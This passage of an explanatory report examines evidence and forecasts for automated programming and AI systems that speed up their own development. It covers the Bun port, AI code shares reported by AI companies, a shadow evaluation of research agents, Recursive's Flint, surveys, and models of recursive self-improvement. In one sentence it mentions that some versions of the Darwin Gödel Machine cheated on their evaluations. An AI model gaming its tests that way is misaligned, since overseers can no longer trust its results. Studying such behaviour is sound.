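An increase of 180% means that k is 2.8. If s is 36%, the formula gives 1.30, which matches the 30% rise in releases. Even if writing code took no time, the factor would be only 1.56. The 36% was chosen here to fit the result, and 180% was the largest increase, not the typical one. But 36% is a believable share for writing code in a job that also includes finding out what users want, agreeing on a design, reviewing, testing and fixing what breaks after release.

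AI can speed up those other activities too, as it did with review at the company that He and colleagues studied, so the bottleneck may move. General-purpose automated programming requires a machine that does the whole job, which would have to remove every bottleneck, including those caused by customers who don't yet know what they want.

The result for downloads needs a different explanation, because a released program has already passed all these stages. People have limited time to try new software, and the programs that developers had not bothered to write before may be the ones that fewest people want. But downloads are an imperfect measure of a program's value. A small tool that saves one office an hour a day is worth having even if nobody else installs it, and AI makes such tools much easier to write.

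### The port of Bun to Rust

Some large jobs avoid most of these bottlenecks. Bun runs JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, outside a browser. Its developers wrote it mostly in Zig, and in 2026 AI agents ported it to another language, Rust. The port came to 535,496 lines and took 11 days, with one engineer supervising.

That is almost 49,000 lines a day. A person who read one line every second for eight hours would get through fewer than 29,000, so the engineer can't have checked the work by reading it all. Automatic checks had to do most of the job, and Bun was very well suited to them:

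- The old version defined the correct behaviour, so anyone unsure what the new one should do could run both and compare the results.
- Bun already had a large set of tests. They are themselves mostly JavaScript or TypeScript programs, so the same tests work whichever language Bun is written in.
- The Rust compiler rejects many common memory errors before the program runs at all, although programmers can switch off some of these checks.

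Few people in 2024 would have expected an AI system to manage this, and it is strong evidence that agents can now handle very large codebases. But nobody had to decide what the program should do, so in Rich and Waters's terms the port is closer to a compiler's work than to the cocktail party description. Anthropic, which sells Claude, has owned Bun since December 2025 and so has an interest in the port's success.

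### How much of their own code AI companies leave to AI

Step 4 of the argument depends specifically on the software AI companies use to build their models. Nearly all the figures about that software come from the companies themselves.

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in October 2024 that more than a quarter of the company's new code was generated by AI, then reviewed and accepted by engineers. In April 2025 he said that well over 30% of the code going into Google's systems involved AI suggestions. The share has probably grown a lot since. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. These figures come from the companies themselves, and both sell AI coding tools.

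Even if the figures are exactly right, they don't measure how much faster the work goes. If people at Anthropic still write as much code as before and Claude's code adds to that, an 80% share means five times as much code. If the total is unchanged, Claude has replaced most of the typing. The company in He and colleagues' study attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI by April 2026, yet its output per developer had only about doubled, and perhaps half of that increase was due to AI.

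Human review may also be becoming less common in AI research and development. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source repositories for such work from 224 organisations. By the end of the study period, at least 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI. A human other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without such traces. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with traces, but this gap disappears when each contributor, rather than each pull request, is given equal weight, so a few very prolific contributors probably cause it. Among the group that the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

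#### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic has tried to estimate how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", which is closer to what matters for step 4. Claude leads when it does the work and people supervise. The company's R&D Automation Index, which tracks this share, rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. This figure is also self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so mistakes the models make in judging AI work could directly affect the index.

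Anthropic also looked for a sustained doubling of its rate of progress that it could attribute to AI, and did not find one. This is consistent with the 26% figure. If 26% of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go about 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed, AI would have to remove half of the total time. The actual speedup is probably smaller than 1.35, because people still have to supervise the work that Claude leads, and training runs take just as long whoever starts them. Some of the work Claude leads may also be experiments that nobody would otherwise have run.

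A company has little commercial reason to publish a finding like this, which makes it more believable than the code shares. The finding doesn't rule out a smaller acceleration, or one that has just begun. Whether such gains could compound is a separate question.

#### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". The company defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system and still set the research priorities.

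*OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), from the news site Help Net Security, reports that over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed human intervention. That is a lot of help for tasks of less than a day, since the definition is based on tasks of a few days. An intern who needs some help is still useful, so the name is fair in that respect. But a system that needs help this often can't run a research project by itself overnight, so researchers' time still limits how much work it can do. OpenAI's next target, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, would have to remove most of that dependence.

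### An independent test of AI research

Outside researchers can rarely test such claims, because the companies keep their research secret. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, worked around this with what they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an AI agent the central question of a good research paper that was not yet public. The researchers who wrote that paper then graded the agent's work as if reviewing it for a leading conference. The agent couldn't have memorised the answer or found it online, and the reviewers had spent months on the same question.

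They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resemble the data it was built for. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, further credit for experiments, and full web access.

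The authors rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 points out of 6. In the second, the agent's central conclusion was that the model contained no useful signal, because a few attempts to find one had failed. The reviewer called this "a huge leap".

The engineering went much better than the research. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing because of a missing directory, and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable text. Before the experiment, most of the eleven collaborators correctly expected the research to fall short, but nine wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve.

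The agents failed mainly at deciding what was worth doing:

- They gave up good ideas too early. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, after small tests that could not have settled the question.
- They used less than half of their credit for the model, although they had been told to use what was left.
- They didn't act properly on criticism. An AI reviewer built into the system never once recommended accepting a draft, and it noticed many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of changing the research.

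The last finding complicates Zitong Yang's doubt about whether AI can judge its own results, because here the judgement was apparently good but the agents couldn't turn it into better research. Kirgis and colleagues rightly point out that the reviewer had no good paper to accept, so it might reject everything. The agents openly abandoned attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and did not cheat as some versions of the Darwin Gödel Machine had.

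Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew they were reading an AI's work, and they might have preferred their own approach to the question. Another run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its own scaffold, failed in nearly all the same ways, so the result doesn't seem to depend on one company's model. Newer models such as Claude Fable 5 might do better.

The most important uncertainty is how much of AI development is open-ended research, which Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know. If most progress comes from improving well-defined measures, such as a model's speed or its error on a fixed test, agents may not need much research taste to speed it up. OpenAI said in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks, which would be work of this kind. But Kirgis and colleagues note that the 81-page document OpenAI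 published about the model's capabilities and safety doesn't mention this.

### Flint, a model built largely by an AI system

Recursive Superintelligence, which Clune co-founded, released a coding model, Flint, on 21 October 2026. According to The Decoder, the company plans to start with AI that improves AI and then move on to other sciences, so Flint is the first product based on the strong route claim.

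Accounts differ on how much AI contributed to Recursive's model Flint. According to Infobae's *Una startup liberó un modelo de IA* (2026), Richard Socher, the company's chief executive, told *Wired* that AI had made and improved almost every aspect of the process behind the model. The company's announcement, *Introducing Flint*, more cautiously credits a "small team of people and agents" with building Flint in under four months, and says that the company's automated research system, the Eureka Machine, helped develop nearly every part.

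The Eureka Machine proposes an idea, writes the code to try it, tests it, and uses the result to decide what to try next. It follows several lines of research at once and combines the ideas that work. *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (Socher, 2026) presents this loop as a way to improve the machinery of AI research.

#### What the Eureka Machine chose

The aim was a model that programs well and runs fast on a laptop. Recursive describes three parts of the work in detail.

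The first was the architecture. Flint is a mixture of experts, a network made of many smaller networks, only a few of which process each token. A computer has to read the active weights from memory for every token, so fewer active weights make the model faster. The Eureka Machine started from a design with 35 billion weights, 3 billion of them active, and tried different numbers and sizes of experts. It chose a design with 40 billion weights, 2.5 billion of them active. Recursive says this version was "projected" to offer the best balance of speed and coding performance among those tested, so the choice was based partly on a forecast.

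After Flint was trained, the Eureka Machine quantized it, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. It stored the output layer, which turns the network's calculations into probabilities for the next token, at 4 bits per weight. Engineers usually keep this layer more precise, but Flint has so few active weights that the output layer is a large part of what the computer reads for each token. Compressing it therefore saves more time than in most models.

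Compression reduces accuracy. To recover the lost accuracy, the Eureka Machine added a stage in which the compressed model trains on its own answers, with the 16-bit version as its teacher. This resembles the self-distillation that Shenfeld and colleagues used to reduce forgetting. According to Recursive, the added stage needed almost half as many training steps as the standard method, and the final model scored within 0.7 points of the 16-bit version.

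The third part was the kernels, short programs that carry out particular calculations on a particular chip. The Eureka Machine wrote new ones for Apple and Nvidia hardware. For recent Apple chips, it combined all the calculations for a token into a single kernel. According to Nvidia, the new code made Flint 55% faster on one of Nvidia's machines without changing the model (Constantin, 2026, *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI*).

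These results are useful, and the decision about the output layer shows that the system can depart from common practice when there is a good reason. But speed, size and the loss of accuracy from compression are targets that a computer can measure quickly, like those that suited AlphaEvolve. Recursive says the Eureka Machine also worked on the training data and training method, which probably matter more for how well Flint programs, but its detailed examples are about making the model fast and small.

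#### What people did

People built the Eureka Machine, decided to make a coding model for laptops and chose the benchmarks it should do well on. It is unclear how much of the remaining work the Eureka Machine did, because "helped to develop" could mean that it made most of the decisions or that engineers picked the best of its many suggestions.

There is also no comparison with a team that had the same computing power but no Eureka Machine, so nobody outside the company can say how much time the system saved. Under four months is fast for a small team, but small teams of good engineers already worked quickly with ordinary coding agents in 2026.

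#### Flint's scores

Recursive reports that Flint solves 74.2% of SWE-bench Verified, 89.7% of SWE-bench Pro v2 and 54.9% of Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work on the command line. Each figure is an average over at least five attempts. SWE-bench Verified contains the faulty tests that OpenAI found, so small differences between Flint and other models on it mean little. Flint's higher score on SWE-bench Pro v2 is surprising, because the original SWE-bench Pro was much harder than SWE-bench Verified. The new version must differ a lot from the original, so the 89.7% shouldn't be compared with earlier SWE-bench Pro scores.

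The company warns that Flint may need more guidance than larger commercial models and advises users to break complex work into smaller tasks.

In late October, Digital Magazin's *Recursive Flint in Ollama braucht mehr als 16 GB RAM* found that all of Flint's performance figures came from its maker, Recursive. Nvidia's speed figure is not really independent either, because Nvidia has invested in Recursive and sells the machine in question. *Wired* tried Flint for several days, and Infobae reports that the model smoothly handled requests for a to-do list, a tool for collecting data from websites and a simple web page. These tests show that Flint works, but the tasks are too basic to confirm a benchmark score.

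Socher said that the work on compression had shrunk Flint by 71%. The download sizes in Digital Magazin match the company's claim. The 16-bit version is 80 GB and the standard version is 23 GB, which is 71% smaller.

#### One turn or a loop

An AI system that builds a model is recursively self-improving only if the model, or something learned while building it, makes the system better at building the next one. Hyperagents achieved a small version of this by editing their own improvement procedure, though their underlying model stayed fixed. Flint has new weights, but Recursive has published no evidence that Flint runs or improves the Eureka Machine. Flint would also be a strange choice for directing AI research, because it is a compact model that needs extra guidance.

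Recursive says its goal is to build "a research process that improves with each model it produces", and it calls Flint the starting point. Flint is therefore at most one turn of this loop, and the turn is complete only if Flint helps improve the system that built it.

Recursive had released an update, Flint 1.1, by early December. IlSoftware.it's *Claude Code gratis e senza cloud* reports that the company had retrained the model to make fewer mistakes when it calls software tools. By Recursive's own figures, the share of tasks Flint completes inside Claude Code rose from 67% to 93.5%. This is a large improvement for users, but companies routinely fix such faults in a second version, and it isn't known whether the Eureka Machine did the retraining or had itself improved in the meantime. The evidence of a loop would be better if gains from Flint enabled the Eureka Machine to build the next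 model with less human work or less computing power than Flint had needed.

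## Forecasts and surveys, and how earlier ones turned out

Some AI companies now predict when AI will develop AI. Forecasts of automated programming go back much further, and the dates given in a few of the older ones have passed, so we can check how accurate those were before relying on the new ones.

### A sorting program in Python

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in May and June 2016 for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). One question was when AI would be able to write short, efficient and readable Python code for simple algorithms such as quicksort, a standard way of sorting a list. The system would get only a specification of what counts as a sorted list and several examples of lists being sorted by quicksort. The respondents' combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of doing this within 8.2 years, by the summer of 2024.

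Individual answers varied widely. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) lists when 17 of the researchers expected the chance to reach 50%. The middle half of their answers ranged from 5 to 15 years, and the full range was 1 to 25 years.

OpenAI's Codex could write programs of this kind in 2021, about three years before the date in the combined forecast. It met the milestone if "given" refers only to what the system receives with the request. Codex had trained on code from GitHub, which contains many copies of quicksort, so it does not qualify if the word also covers training. Under that stricter reading, a system would have to work out a sorting method from a definition and a few examples.

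The strict reading is close to the route claim, since it tests whether a machine can learn to program something it has not seen. The loose reading is about the outcome, and the researchers were clearly too cautious only on that reading.

A related milestone was learning to sort lists of numbers much longer than any in the training data, without any hint about the form of the solution. Respondents expected this after 6.2 years, in the second half of 2022.

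### How well the 2016 forecasts did overall

Levermore (2023) checked all 32 of the survey's narrow milestones in February 2023. The respondents' answers implied that about nine should have happened by then, and he judged that ten had, including both of the milestones above. Some of these judgements are debatable, and he gives a range of 7 to 15.

He also calculated a Brier score, the average of

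(p − o)²

where p is the probability that the forecasters gave to an event and o is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. The researchers got 0.21. With every date moved later by a factor of 1.5 the score would have been about 0.27, and with every date moved earlier by the same factor 0.29.

That is only slightly better than guessing. The Python milestone also shows that the method is a little harsh. The median answers were a 10% chance after 3 years, 50% after 10 and 90% after 20. Levermore rounded down to the nearest of these points, so the forecast counted as 10% at the time of scoring and the penalty was 0.81. A straight line between the first two points would give about 24% and a penalty of 0.57.

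Randomly shuffling the dates among the milestones worsened the score to 0.31, so the researchers had some idea of which abilities would come first. But text and programming advanced faster than they expected, and games and robotics more slowly. A forecaster can therefore be about right on AI in general and still predict that programming advances will come later than they do.

### Intel's two decades

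Fully automated machine programming "may be more than two decades away", according to Intel's *The Three Pillars of Machine Programming Provide Core Concepts for Research Advances*. The page is undated, but it describes a code-comparison system that Intel (2020) announced on 29 July 2020. Gottschlich (2020), who founded and directed Intel's research on the subject, gave the same estimate, "at least 2+ decades away", in slides for a talk on 28 September 2020. That would put full automation in 2040 or later, so it is too early to call the forecast wrong.

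Gottschlich's end-point is also very demanding. It requires at least a thousandfold improvement in productivity over human work in 2020, and software better than the best human programmers can write, for instance in correctness, speed and security. For comparison, output per developer only about doubled at the company that He and colleagues studied. A machine could meet Rich and Waters's three conditions and still fall far short of Gottschlich's end-point.

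Intel's researchers divided the problem into intention (finding out what the user wants), invention (creating the algorithms and data structures) and adaptation (fitting the program to changing hardware and software). In September 2020, Gottschlich asked whether anyone could build a general-purpose system in which the user only states an intention. Within a year, Codex was turning English descriptions into Python. AI agents have since ported Bun to Rust, a very large piece of adaptation, in 11 days. Parts of the programme have therefore moved much faster than the "two decades" forecast, but completing it may still take that long.

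### Promises that came too early

Forecasters have also expected advances too early. I. J. Good, whose 1965 argument is the origin of step 4, thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

In programming, the usual mistake was to expect each new tool to make programmers unnecessary. Rich and Waters use spreadsheets as an example. People first welcomed them as a way to get work done without hiring a programmer or learning to program. Millions of office workers can now build their own calculations without hiring a programmer. But anyone who has to maintain a complicated spreadsheet for years does much the same work as a programmer, including finding errors and updating the spreadsheet when the business changes.

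Rich and Waters also expected demand for software to grow as it became cheaper to make. If programmers become ten times as productive, customers may ask for systems ten times as large. On this view, someone could correctly forecast what machines will be able to write and still be wrong to conclude that programming will end. They compared future automatic programming to a vacuum cleaner, which saves a lot of effort but still needs someone to push it, rather than to a self-cleaning oven. Language models have weakened the comparison, since an agent can now work for hours without human input.

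### Newer programming milestones

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), report a much larger survey, which 2,778 researchers answered in October 2023. It added several milestones that are closer to real software work. The respondents gave at least a 50% chance that the following two would be feasible by 2028:

- building a website from scratch that can take payments, including the part users see, the part that runs on the server and a secure connection to the payment system;
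- downloading an open language model and training it further so that it improves on a chosen benchmark.

In both cases the system gets a description of the task and no further human help. "Feasible" means one of the best-resourced AI developers could do it in less than a year if it chose to.

Agents have very probably met the second milestone already, since Claude Opus 5 did much the same on the finance task in the Vals RSI Index. The first milestone is harder to settle. Agents now routinely build web applications, but showing that a payment system is secure takes expert inspection as well as a working demonstration.

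A third new milestone required an AI to take a one-sentence research question in machine learning, run a study and write a paper good enough for a leading conference. Kirgis and colleagues ran a very similar test on two agent-written papers in 2026, and both failed. If AI reaches the engineering milestones early but not this one, the dates in forecasts that treat AI development as mainly a programming problem will prove too early.

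### Current forecasts

One milestone in the AI Futures Project's forecasts of AI progress is the automated coder, an AI that can do all the coding work of a leading AI developer. The project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, and the forecaster Eli Lifland gave separate dates for it in the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, and by August both expected it slightly sooner. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had estimated when an AI will build its own successor without human involvement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives a target date for an automated AI researcher.

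Broader forecasts come from Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit predictions, and from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the forecasts of AI experts with those of superforecasters, people whose past predictions were unusually accurate. It counts an AI as general only if it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

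The dates in the table are the points at which the forecaster or group gives a 50% chance, unless it states otherwise.

| Source and time of forecast | What has to happen | Method or condition | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | AI does all the coding at a leading AI developer | Model and judgement | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland, April 2026 | The same | Model and judgement | Mid-2030 |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | Company target, no probability | March 2028 |
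| Jack Clark, May 2026 | AI builds its successor without people | Personal judgement | About 30% by 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | About 1,800 forecasters | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | About 1,900 forecasters | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, April–May 2026 | AI outperforms nearly all professionals in non-physical work | If it happens before 2100 | 2047 |
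| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, April–May 2026 | The same | If it happens before 2100 | 2050 |
| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | If science continues undisrupted | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | Machines could take over every occupation | Survey | 2116 |

#### Different questions and real disagreements

Much of the spread in these forecasts arises because they predict different milestones. An AI company is an unusually easy place to automate coding. The people who request the software are expert programmers, they can test much of it automatically, and they can tolerate a failed experiment. A bank with old COBOL programs has none of these advantages. An automated coder could therefore exist for years before AI could write every kind of software without a programmer.

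None of the forecasts in the table is for general-purpose automated programming itself. Automating AI research is harder, because it also requires choosing which experiments are worth running. The institute's definition is broader still and includes lawyers and accountants as well as programmers. An AI that met it could almost certainly do general-purpose automated programming, but that ability could come decades before the rest.

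The Metaculus question on the "first general AI system" requires a single system to pass a long Turing test, answer exam questions, solve programming problems and assemble a model car. AI could meet the programming requirement long before it meets the robotics one, which would delay the date for the whole question.

A forecast date can also look earlier than it is when it assumes the event will happen. The institute's experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that general AI exists. Their median date of 2050 assumes this agreement happens, so their overall chance of it by 2050 is about 40% (half of 80%).

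Some of the disagreement is real, however. Clark gives about a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its successor without people by the end of 2028. Such a system must also do the coding, so he should give automated coding at least the same chance by then, unless he has in mind a successor much simpler than a leading company's next model. Lifland doesn't reach 50% for automated coding, the easier milestone, until mid-2030.

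OpenAI's date should be treated separately from the forecasts because it is a target, and companies often miss their targets. OpenAI and Anthropic also benefit when investors believe such systems are close. Their dates could still be right, and their staff have seen unreleased models, but this incentive is a reason to give more weight to forecasts from people with less to gain.

### From a time horizon to a date

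The AI Futures Project bases its model on METR's time horizon. The forecasters estimate how fast the horizon is growing, how that growth rate will change, and how long the horizon must be before an AI can do all of a company's coding. The full model also includes the supply of computing power and how much AI speeds up its own development. A much simpler version can show how the main assumptions work.

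As in the earlier extrapolation to a working month, growing from a horizon h to a required horizon H takes n = log₂(H/h) doublings, each lasting a constant time d. If each doubling after the first instead takes only a fraction r of the time of the one before, the wait is

d × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

The next table starts from Claude Mythos Preview's 16 hours in mid-March 2026 and uses a working year of 2,000 hours. The dates illustrate the calculation and do not come from the project.

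| Required horizon | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | 4 months at first, each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 working year | April 2030 | July 2028 | December 2027 |
| 10 working years | March 2032 | August 2029 | May 2028 |
| 100 working years | February 2034 | September 2030 | September 2028 |

The forecast date depends most on how the doubling time changes. For a required horizon of 100 working years, the dates in the three columns are more than five years apart. Forecasters have data on the current doubling time, which the AI Futures Project puts at 4 to 4.5 months, but they have to guess how it will change.

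In the last column, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so infinitely many fit into 40 months and the horizon becomes infinite in July 2029. An infinite horizon would mean that the length of a task no longer matters. This may happen at some level of skill, since a programmer who can manage a ten-year project can probably manage a twenty-year one. But a few years of measurements can't show whether AI systems are approaching that level, and the recent acceleration could be a single jump caused by new training methods.

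Nobody has measured the required horizon either, so two people can agree on every measurement so far and still disagree about it by a large factor. At a constant four months per doubling, the two years between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates amount to six doublings, or a 64-fold difference in the required horizon.

The date also depends on the choice of tasks. On work from OpenAI's own researchers, the horizon is about a sixteenth as long as on METR's newest tests. Making up that difference takes four doublings, which would add another 16 months at the same rate. An automated coder has to do the company's actual work, so the shorter horizon is arguably the better starting point.

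Formal models also disagree with one another. Grace and colleagues cite a review of earlier models that forecast when general or transformative AI would arrive, and the models' median dates ranged from 2052 to later than 3000. A formal model makes the assumptions behind a forecast easier to inspect, but the date it gives is still unreliable if those assumptions are poor.

### The effect of the question's wording

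In all their surveys, Grace and colleagues asked one group of respondents when machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and another group when machines could take over every *occupation*. These should be nearly the same event, because an occupation is made up of tasks. But in 2016, respondents gave a 50% chance of the first happening within 45 years and the second within 122 years. In 2023, the corresponding dates were 2047 and 2116.

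The answers about AI research have the same problem. Grace and colleagues report that in 2016 the median forecast for when machines could take over the job of AI researcher ranged from 80 to 124 years away, depending on where respondents had studied. Yet respondents to the same survey gave even odds that machines would do every task, including AI research, decades sooner. A headline such as "experts expect AI researchers to keep their jobs until the next century" would therefore have been accurate in 2016 but barely informative.

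Forecasts also depend on whether respondents are asked for a date or a probability. In 2023, respondents who named the year in which full human-level AI would reach a 50% chance put it 17 years away. Among those who instead gave probabilities for fixed years, the answers implied a 50% chance 34 years away. Grace and colleagues average the two because nobody knows which way of asking gives better forecasts. This is a reasonable compromise, but the average doesn't match either group's forecast.

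The choice of respondents can have a similar effect. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reports a 2025 survey in which 23 of 25 AI experts said that automating AI research *could* lead to an intelligence explosion, a rapid chain of AI systems designing better ones. That is a much weaker claim than saying it probably will, and 25 people is a small group. The median answer among the 2023 respondents was an even chance that a similar argument was broadly correct, but only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people in every profession within two years of reaching human level.

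### How forecasters respond to new evidence

Between 2016 and 2022, the date by which survey respondents expected machines to be able to do every task moved by only one year, from 2061 to 2060. By October 2023, 14 months after the 2022 survey, it had moved to 2047. ChatGPT came out between those two surveys. The technology hadn't advanced by 13 years in that time, so respondents probably reacted mainly to what they could now see for themselves.

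In 2023, the Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system was 2039. In early 2025 it was 2031, and in July 2026 it was October 2032. Forecasts can move later even while the measured abilities of AI systems grow quickly.

The survey's respondents know the technology well, but most don't specialise in predicting it. In 2023, only 7.6% said they had thought a great deal about when human-level AI would arrive, and the survey took a median of about 16 minutes. People with strong prior views are therefore unlikely to have dominated the sample, but many of the answers were quick guesses. Averaging can cancel the random errors in those guesses, but not a mistake that most respondents share.

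The Forecasting Research Institute has found evidence of such a shared mistake, concluding in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The 2016 respondents made the same kind of error about programming, which is a reason to suspect that the panel's late dates should be earlier. But the panel's error concerned benchmarks, and AI has improved more slowly at turning code into finished software than at passing tests, so an expert could badly underestimate next year's scores and still be about right on when AI will outperform nearly all professionals.

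## The arguments over how near such systems are

Most people who expect automated programming within a few years believe that AI will speed up its own development. Those who put it decades away tend to think that today's systems lack an ability that more of the same training won't provide, or that progress depends on things other than intelligence, such as chips and customers. Someone can be right about one of these points and wrong about the others.

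### Whether AI progress can feed itself

Good argued in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that this doesn't follow, because improvements may get harder to find.

Suppose a company keeps doubling its algorithmic efficiency, which means halving the computing power it needs to train a model of a given ability. The first doubling takes six months, and each later one needs twice as much research as the one before. The company has a fixed number of people and chips, but each doubling gives it better AI, which multiplies the amount of research it does per month by f. Each doubling then takes 2/f times as long as the one before.

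| f | Months for each of the first five doublings | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (AI gives no help) | 6, 12, 24, 48, 96 | 186 |
| 1.5 | 6, 8, 10.7, 14.2, 19.0 | 58 |
| 2 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 30 |
| 2.5 | 6, 4.8, 3.8, 3.1, 2.5 | 20 |

With f at 1.5, AI saves the company more than ten years, but progress still slows down. It speeds up only if f is above 2. A real company can hide the slowdown by hiring more people and buying more chips, so fast progress doesn't prove that the loop sustains itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the same idea as a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic. The effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1, and die out if it is below 1. A system's number can rise above 1 before anyone notices an acceleration.

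#### An estimate of the feedback

Cunningham and colleagues write the condition for a self-sustaining acceleration as a product of three numbers:

(return to research) × (research effort gained per unit of capability) × (capability gained per unit of efficiency) > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. The return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1. The last number is about 6.5, so the middle one must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means a model one ECI point better must make AI research about 15% more productive.

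They estimate that the actual figure is 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in early 2025, when studies had not clearly found that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, since the sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09. At that rate, f in the small model is about 1.5, so the second row of the table is close to how they see the present.

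This verdict could easily be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a twofold gain would mean only 4% a point. But 9% is an average over 16 points. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight, the recent figure would be 19%, well above the threshold. The threshold is uncertain too. One estimate they cite has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year. If research effort still only triples, about 7% a point would be enough to sustain the loop, and the 9% figure already exceeds that. They call their calibration very rough and expect the feedback to be getting stronger.

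Naam, who trusts company data on real work more than benchmarks, thinks the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, less than a doubling would be enough. The difference matters a lot for timing, because a few better models might close the smaller gap but probably not the larger one.

#### The case that the acceleration has begun

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Some outside evidence supports the speedup. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports a finding that Anthropic is developing its systems twice as quickly as last year. But leading AI companies have also been doubling or tripling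 their staff every year and adding chips even faster, so the finding doesn't show how much of the speedup came from AI.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tries to isolate AI's contribution. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He calculates that, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone more than doubled the output of the company's researchers under every model he tried. Others at METR disagree with him. His assumption about the code is also a big one, because agents make it very easy to write more lines than a job needs. In a review of a risk report by Anthropic, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and its wording. METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking that AI research could speed up a great deal before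 it is fully automated.

The views of Amodei and of Cunningham and colleagues conflict less than they seem to. AI can be speeding up progress, as Amodei says, while the loop remains too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself. In a note for METR (2026), two of the researchers behind the paper add that they can't rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration". They list many reasons it might fizzle out but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

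A paper of 28 September 2026 takes the possibility just as seriously. Its more than 20 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have long warned about AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. According to the magazine *Exame*, they write that some tentative extrapolations have AI automating months-long research projects by mid-2028. The list of names shows that concern about runaway progress is no longer confined to the companies' critics. But the paper adds little evidence about the date, because the extrapolations depend on the same few years of data as everyone else's.

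#### Why an acceleration might stop

AI helps more with some parts of model development than with others. Suppose two processes each account for half the computation used in training, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total by 45%, and making it infinitely efficient cuts the total by only 50%. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". They also mention natural limits. Kernels that use half of a chip's capacity, for example, can become at most twice as fast, so work like the Eureka Machine's on Flint can't keep producing gains indefinitely.

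*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that helps pick apples but reaches only the lower branches. Evidence from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible, fits this well. According to The Decoder, 82 improvements had made the training 33 times faster, and by METR's very uncertain estimate each further 1% took people about 16 hours of work, or $2,500. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a version that people had already optimised heavily. By that estimate, people would have gained about 4% for $10,000, but the agents contributed only a little.

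Better models can solve harder research problems, however, so the important question is how much more research each new model makes possible. A company could find out by giving a new model to a randomly chosen half of its research teams a month before the others. If those teams got 15% more done for every ECI point the new model gained over the old one, and the same happened with two or three models in a row, the sceptics would be wrong about the loop. Another few years of gains of 5% or less per point would count heavily against Amodei's view of where the loop is going.

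### Whether a system has to keep learning on the job

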